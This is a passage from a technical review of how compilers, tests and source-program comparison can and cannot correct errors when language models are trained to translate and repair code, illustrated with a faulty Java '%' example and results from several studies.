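- **Generation:** the model has to write a task on which the error leads to a wrong answer.
- **Key:** the key for that task has to be correct.
- **Passage:** at least one of the eight attempts, but not all of them, has to match the key.

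The last condition can block training on the errors a model makes most consistently. Chauhan and colleagues planted a second misreading, in which the model counted from zero when asked for the k-th smallest number in a list. The model made this mistake in at least 99% of its answers. In the first round of one run, the unaffected model's key was correct for 395 of 428 such tasks, but only one task passed the filter. After six rounds, 73 had passed, and the share of misread answers had fallen from 100% to 96%.

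If a model solves each task 30% of the time, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer on about 94% of tasks. If it solves each task 1% of the time, that falls to about 8%. Reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task has the same problem, because it has nothing to reward when every attempt fails. More attempts, a hint or a worked example from another model might start the correction, but Chauhan and colleagues did not test these.

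The generation gate can also narrow over time. In one of the Python runs, the model wrote 60 tasks involving the rounding error and 128 involving the `//` and `%` error in the first round. In the third round, it wrote only 20 and 24.

### New errors in place of the old one

Correcting the "at most" misreading created a new error. When the limit was not in the list, the model increasingly counted the next value above it. In one solution, it included 17 among the prices that were at most 16. In the run that reached 0.88, the share of answers to such questions that were too high rose from 0.07 to 0.46. When the model gave its single most likely answer, it got 23 of the 50 such questions right, down from 37 before the correction.

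The training tasks could not rule out the new rule, "also count the nearest value at or above the limit", because it gives the same answer as the correct rule whenever the list contains the limit. Only four of the 10,924 tasks about limits had a list without it. Some of the training solutions also contained faulty reasoning. Of the 840 solutions that Chauhan and colleagues could analyse, 11% listed a value above the limit but still reached the right total, so the filter accepted them.

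The `%` correction had a similar side effect. In Python, −90 % 9 is 0, but after training the model often answered 9. It seemed to have learned to add the divisor whenever the two numbers had different signs, which is right only if there is a remainder. This error made up 29% to 38% of answers on exact divisions, up from 10% before training. It also became more common in one control run, so the corrective tasks cannot be its only cause.

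A translator could make the same sort of mistake. If all its corrections came from Python programs with negative numbers, it might also start writing `floorMod` when translating from C, where `%` already behaves as it does in Java. It would still pass every test in a set of only the original errors, so developers also need to test similar cases that the model handled correctly before training.

Chauhan and colleagues tried to prevent the new "at most" error by asking the model for tasks that left the limit out of the list. None of the 2,061 tasks they could check did so. Instead, the model often changed the specification, for example by adding that the limit itself did not count. The original model also made such changes, but it left the limit out of the list in 27% of its tasks, so the planted training examples, which always included the limit, probably caused part of the problem. Where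 the new wording excluded the limit, the unaffected model followed that wording, so its key agreed with the misreading.

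## What compilers, tests and other outside checks can correct

Training did not correct the misreading of "at most" because the model's own programs produced the reference answers. An outside check, such as a compiler, a test suite or the program to be translated, does not depend on the model's interpretation, but it can correct only the errors it exposes.

### What each check establishes

The table puts five checks in rough order of strength and applies them to the Java draft of `hourOfDay`.

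| Check | What a pass establishes | Errors that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The code follows the language's grammar | The faulty `%`, and any undeclared variable |
| Compiling | Names and types also fit together | The faulty `%` |
| Passing tests | The outputs are right for the tested inputs | The faulty `%`, if no test has a date before 1970 |
| Matching the source program | Both versions agree on every input tried | The faulty `%`, if no input is that early, and any bug in the Python |
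| Matching what the user meant | The code does what the person wanted | None |

*Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (Rozière, Zhang et al., 2021) gives an example of code that parses but does not compile. In Python, `x & 1 == 1` tests whether a number is odd. Java accepts the syntax but applies `==` before `&`, which would combine a number with a truth value, so the compiler rejects it. In another of the paper's examples, `x /= 2` drops the remainder in Java but keeps the fraction in Python. A translation that copies this line unchanged runs in Python without an error, so only the output reveals the mistake.

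Somebody has to work out the right answers for ordinary tests, but in translation, running the source program gives them for any input. Software can therefore easily compare the source program and its translation on thousands of inputs. *Kaizen* (2026) describes a system that does this for programs translated from CUDA to OpenMP, two ways of writing code for parallel hardware. The system also rewrites the source program without changing its behaviour, because a reliable translator should handle every version.

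The choice of inputs still matters. Half of all 64-bit integers are negative, so a test with ten random timestamps would miss the faulty `%` only about once in a thousand tries, but one with ten timestamps from a server's recent logs would always miss it because they are all positive. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out that passing tests shows only that two programs agree on the tested inputs. *CodePivot* (2026) defines two programs as equivalent relative to a set of tests if they pass the same ones, so two programs that fail the same test with different wrong answers would count as equivalent.

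Comparing a translation with its source cannot establish the last row. For example, `hour_of_day` returns the hour in Greenwich, so if the user wanted the hour in Tokyo, even a perfect translation would be wrong.

### Filtering translations by tests

Rozière and colleagues used tests to choose training data for translation between Java, Python and C++:

1. A tool called EvoSuite writes tests for a Java function.
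2. Other software makes small deliberate changes to the function. The tests are good enough only if they expose more than 90% of these changes.
3. A script rewrites the tests in Python and C++, with the same inputs and expected outputs.
4. A translation model writes 20 versions in each language, and the first version that passes every test joins the training data.

Of 333,542 Java functions, 103,488 got good enough tests. Training on the translations that passed these tests raised the average share of correct translations over six directions from 53.7% to 66.3%. Python to Java rose from 45.7% to 58.2%, and Python to C++ from 32.6% to 56.7%. The starting models were small Transformers that had learned by back-translation from untested pairs, so the gain combines the effects of filtering and further training.

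The quality of the tests mattered too. In a simplified version of the method, dropping the 90% rule lowered the average from 60.1% to 58.7%, and most of the loss was in Python to Java.

More data that passed the tests did not always help. In a version that rebuilt the training set between rounds, the fourth round had more pairs than the third, but the average fell from 63.1% to 59.4%. Rozière and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference between the generated tests and the benchmark's tests in what counts as a correct translation. For example, a Java factorial function with 64-bit integers returns a negative number for 21, because the true answer is too large to store. Python's integers have no such limit, so the natural Python translation returns the true answer and fails a test based on the Java. The filter required translations to match the source, even where the programmer wanted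 something different, so the model learned to imitate Java's limit. Its translations then passed the generated tests but failed some of the benchmark's.

To reduce such overflows, they kept the integers in their tests below about 46,000 in absolute value. For `hourOfDay`, that would limit the tests to times within about 13 hours of the start of 1970. Such tests could expose the faulty `%`, but not an error that first appears on the second day.

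Recent systems use the same compiler and test results as rewards. In *Bootstrapping Code Translation with Weighted Multilanguage Exploration*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a translation a reward of 1 if it compiles and passes every test, and 0 otherwise. They began with 5,584 Python functions and used fixed rules to convert the tests into Java and C++. Each successful translation can then serve as a new source program, so the model also practises translating from Java and C++.

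This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 68.50% to 83.84% on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several languages, but only from 88.22% to 89.24% on a second benchmark. Some of the larger gain may come from better presentation of the output. On HumanEval-X, the untrained Qwen3-32B correctly translated fewer C++ programs into Java than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B (60.98% against 75.00%), which is hard to explain by translation skill alone.

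Running tests in many languages during training is slow. Yuki, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision*, therefore trained a second model on real test results in 25 languages and used its scores as the reward. Their 4B translator improved by 13% on average, measured by running its code against tests. But part of the check no longer comes from outside, so if the scoring model misses an error that a test would catch, training rewards the translator for making it.

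*QiMeng-MuPa* (2025) has a related weakness. One model translates between C and CUDA, another writes the tests, and each filters the other's training data. If the tests don't cover the inputs that the translator gets wrong, the faulty translation stays in the training data.

### Training on unchecked bugs

The *HELO-APR* experiments show how much unchecked data can harm repair. Wang, Yang and colleagues normally tested both the corrected programs and the bugs they carried over from C++ to Ruby and Rust. The table shows pass@1 for repair after the full training, with and without these checks.

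| Training data | DeepSeek-Coder, Ruby | DeepSeek-Coder, Rust | CodeLlama, Ruby | CodeLlama, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.77 | 37.57 | 2.17 | 1.16 |
| Unchecked pairs | 4.95 | 2.89 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Checked pairs | 41.80 | 55.49 | 12.38 | 11.56 |

Training on unchecked pairs was far worse than no training. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to corrected programs that did not work and bugs that did not match the originals. They removed both checks at once, so the experiment cannot show which check mattered more.

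The collapse is surprisingly steep, because removing the parser's checks from Break-It-Fix-It lowered its score by only 6.5 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which generated these pairs, is a strong model that should have got many of them right. The models may also have learned a bad output format from the unchecked data, such as unfinished programs. The result is good evidence for checking machine-made pairs, but the size of the effect may differ on other datasets.

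Even their 90% test coverage requirement would do little to catch the error in `hourOfDay`. The function has no branches, so a single test with a date in 2020 covers all of it without exposing the faulty `%`.

### Which errors a message helps to repair

An outside check can also show the model what went wrong. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven general models up to four chances to repair their own Python programs, with no extra training. After each failure, the model received its program and the error message.

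On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors (using an undefined variable or function), 66% of syntax errors and 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer. Failed assertions were the most common kind of first failure.

The likely reason is that some messages reveal more than others. For the Java draft, the compiler would report that line 3 lacks a semicolon, which is practically the correction. A failed test would show that the function returned −1 instead of 23, but the model would still have to work out that `%` was responsible.

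However, the messages may not explain the whole difference. Wrong answers probably come from harder problems, and the models repaired about 63% of wrong answers on MBPP, which has shorter problems. Some of the easily repaired errors may not have been coding mistakes, because Arimbur found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning text sometimes interfered with the software that extracted its code. The same tests supplied both the feedback and the scores, as in several of the earlier repair studies.

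Feedback was more useful to stronger models. Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of the HumanEval problems with five independent attempts and no feedback, compared with 76.8% when it repaired its first attempt. Llama 3.3 70B solved more with repair, 93.3% compared with 90.9% for independent attempts, and repair used less than half as many tokens.

### Valid code with the wrong meaning

When there is no source program to run, a compiler may be the only automatic check available. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how much this check misses when a model translates mathematical statements from English into Lean. Lean can check that a statement is well formed, but not that it is the one the mathematician intended.

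The study used 227 statements from university textbooks and a GPT-5.2 agent with access to compiler feedback, a search of Lean's library, and first drafts from a specialised model. An output counted as faithful if it compiled and both judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave it at least 9 out of 10.

| Tools | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
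| Compiler feedback only | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| All three | 198 | 131 | 67 |

With all three tools, 87.2% of the outputs compiled, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Averaged over the other tool settings, compiler feedback raised the share that compiled by 49.3 percentage points. Outputs that the judges accepted made up 27.2 points of that gain, and outputs that they rejected made up the other 22.1. Feedback therefore produced many more statements with the right meaning, but it also turned many obvious failures into wrong statements that compile.

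One of these concerned a set of matrices that contains every product and every inverse of its members. Any such set should contain the identity matrix. The Lean version compiles but is false, because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity. As with the faulty `%`, an operation that looks familiar behaves differently in an unusual case. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave this output 10 out of 10.

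The judges were too strict more often than too lenient. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections and considered the other 13 outputs faithful. If the judges made mistakes at the same rate in the other settings, genuine errors would account for a little over a third of the compilation gain instead of nearly half. An expert agreed with the judges on 67 of 70 outputs that both had accepted. This is reassuring because GPT-5.2 was judging its own agent's work and could have shared its errors.

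Newer models have narrowed the gap. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had no tools and one attempt per statement. Their translations compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found that only 4 of the 54 rejections were translation errors, but Opus was partly reviewing its own output. Nobody reviewed the accepted statements, so these models may make other errors that the experiment missed.

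Zhang and colleagues explain the change with a calculation. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful outputs and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's outputs are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct, but if only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% of its rejections are correct. So if a developer uses an older model to filter code from a much better one, most of the discarded programs may be correct.

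### Keeping invented bugs realistic

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 900 Python tasks with a method that ties the model's invented bugs to real ones. The model earned a reward for a bug if the program ran, failed at least one test and was neither too easy nor impossible for the model to repair.

Rewards from tests alone let the bugs become unrealistic, so the researchers collected 900 reference bugs, a quarter from each of the four sources in the table. The model received a small extra reward for producing a bug that resembled the reference bugs, and it practiced repair partly on the reference bugs themselves. The table shows the share of bugs repaired on 127 other tasks.

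| Source of the test bugs | Tests only | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| People's changes to correct code | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People's changes to a model's faulty code | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Errors by gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The average before training was 25.8%. Compared with self-play that used only tests, each use of the reference bugs added less than two percentage points on its own, but the two together added seven. The gain on people's changes to correct code is about two bugs, too few to draw much of a conclusion from.

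The Qwen2.5-Coder-7B row is the most relevant to self-repair, because it covers real errors that the same model made before training. The share it could repair more than doubled after training. This is some of the best evidence that training can help a model repair its own kind of mistakes, although its drafts after training may contain different ones.

The method depends on thorough tests and on reference bugs that resemble those the model will meet. It would miss any shared error that the tests do not expose. Suppose the correct `hourOfDay` came with tests for recent dates only, and the model changed `floorMod` back to `%`. Every test would still pass, so the software would penalise the model for failing to create a bug. The model would never practise repairing that error, even if the reference set contained very similar bugs.

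### Giving well-tested corrections more weight

Most self-repair training gives every accepted correction the same weight. Long, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Evidence Should a Coding Agent's Self-Correction Carry?*, propose giving more weight to corrections with more support from tests. They run the draft and the correction on the same tests and note whether each result was fixed, broken or unchanged. Each test also gets a relevance score, based on how closely the text of the code change resembles the test's inputs, outputs and messages. If p₁ to pₙ are the tests' shares of the total relevance, the amount of evidence is

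E = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

With four equally relevant tests, E is 4. If one test has 97% of the relevance and the other three have 1% each, E is about 1.06. The method uses E to estimate how much more likely the correction is to fix a result than to break one, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. A correction that fixes all four tests gets a weight of 0.83 if the tests are equally relevant and 0.54 if one test has 97% of the relevance. The weight multiplies the loss on the correction, and a separate term keeps the model close to its earlier version.

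They tried one round of this training with three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on four sets of 500 problems. Of the twelve results, one was a clear gain: DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B went from 15.0% to 20.4% on CodeARC, where a model must write a program from examples of the program's behaviour. Two were clear losses, both for Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 36 solved problems to 2 on one set and from 31 to 4 on another. The other nine showed no clear gain or loss. In total, the models solved 985 problems before training and 954 after it.

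The abstract reports the gain on CodeARC but mentions the other settings without their results, which makes the method look better than it is. The paper also compares the method only with the untrained model. Without a run that weighted every correction equally, it is unclear whether the weighting helped or hurt.

The method assumes that the tests are correct, that similar wording is a good guide to relevance, and that each test adds something new. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption can fail, because copying every test doubles E. In the example with four equally relevant tests, copying them all would raise the weight from 0.83 to 0.91 with no new evidence.

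The original draft of `hourOfDay` lacks a semicolon, so it fails every test. Suppose the model adds the semicolon but keeps the faulty `%`, and all four tests use recent dates. Every result changes from fail to pass, so with equal relevance the correction gets a weight of 0.83, and the model trains on a target that still contains the error.
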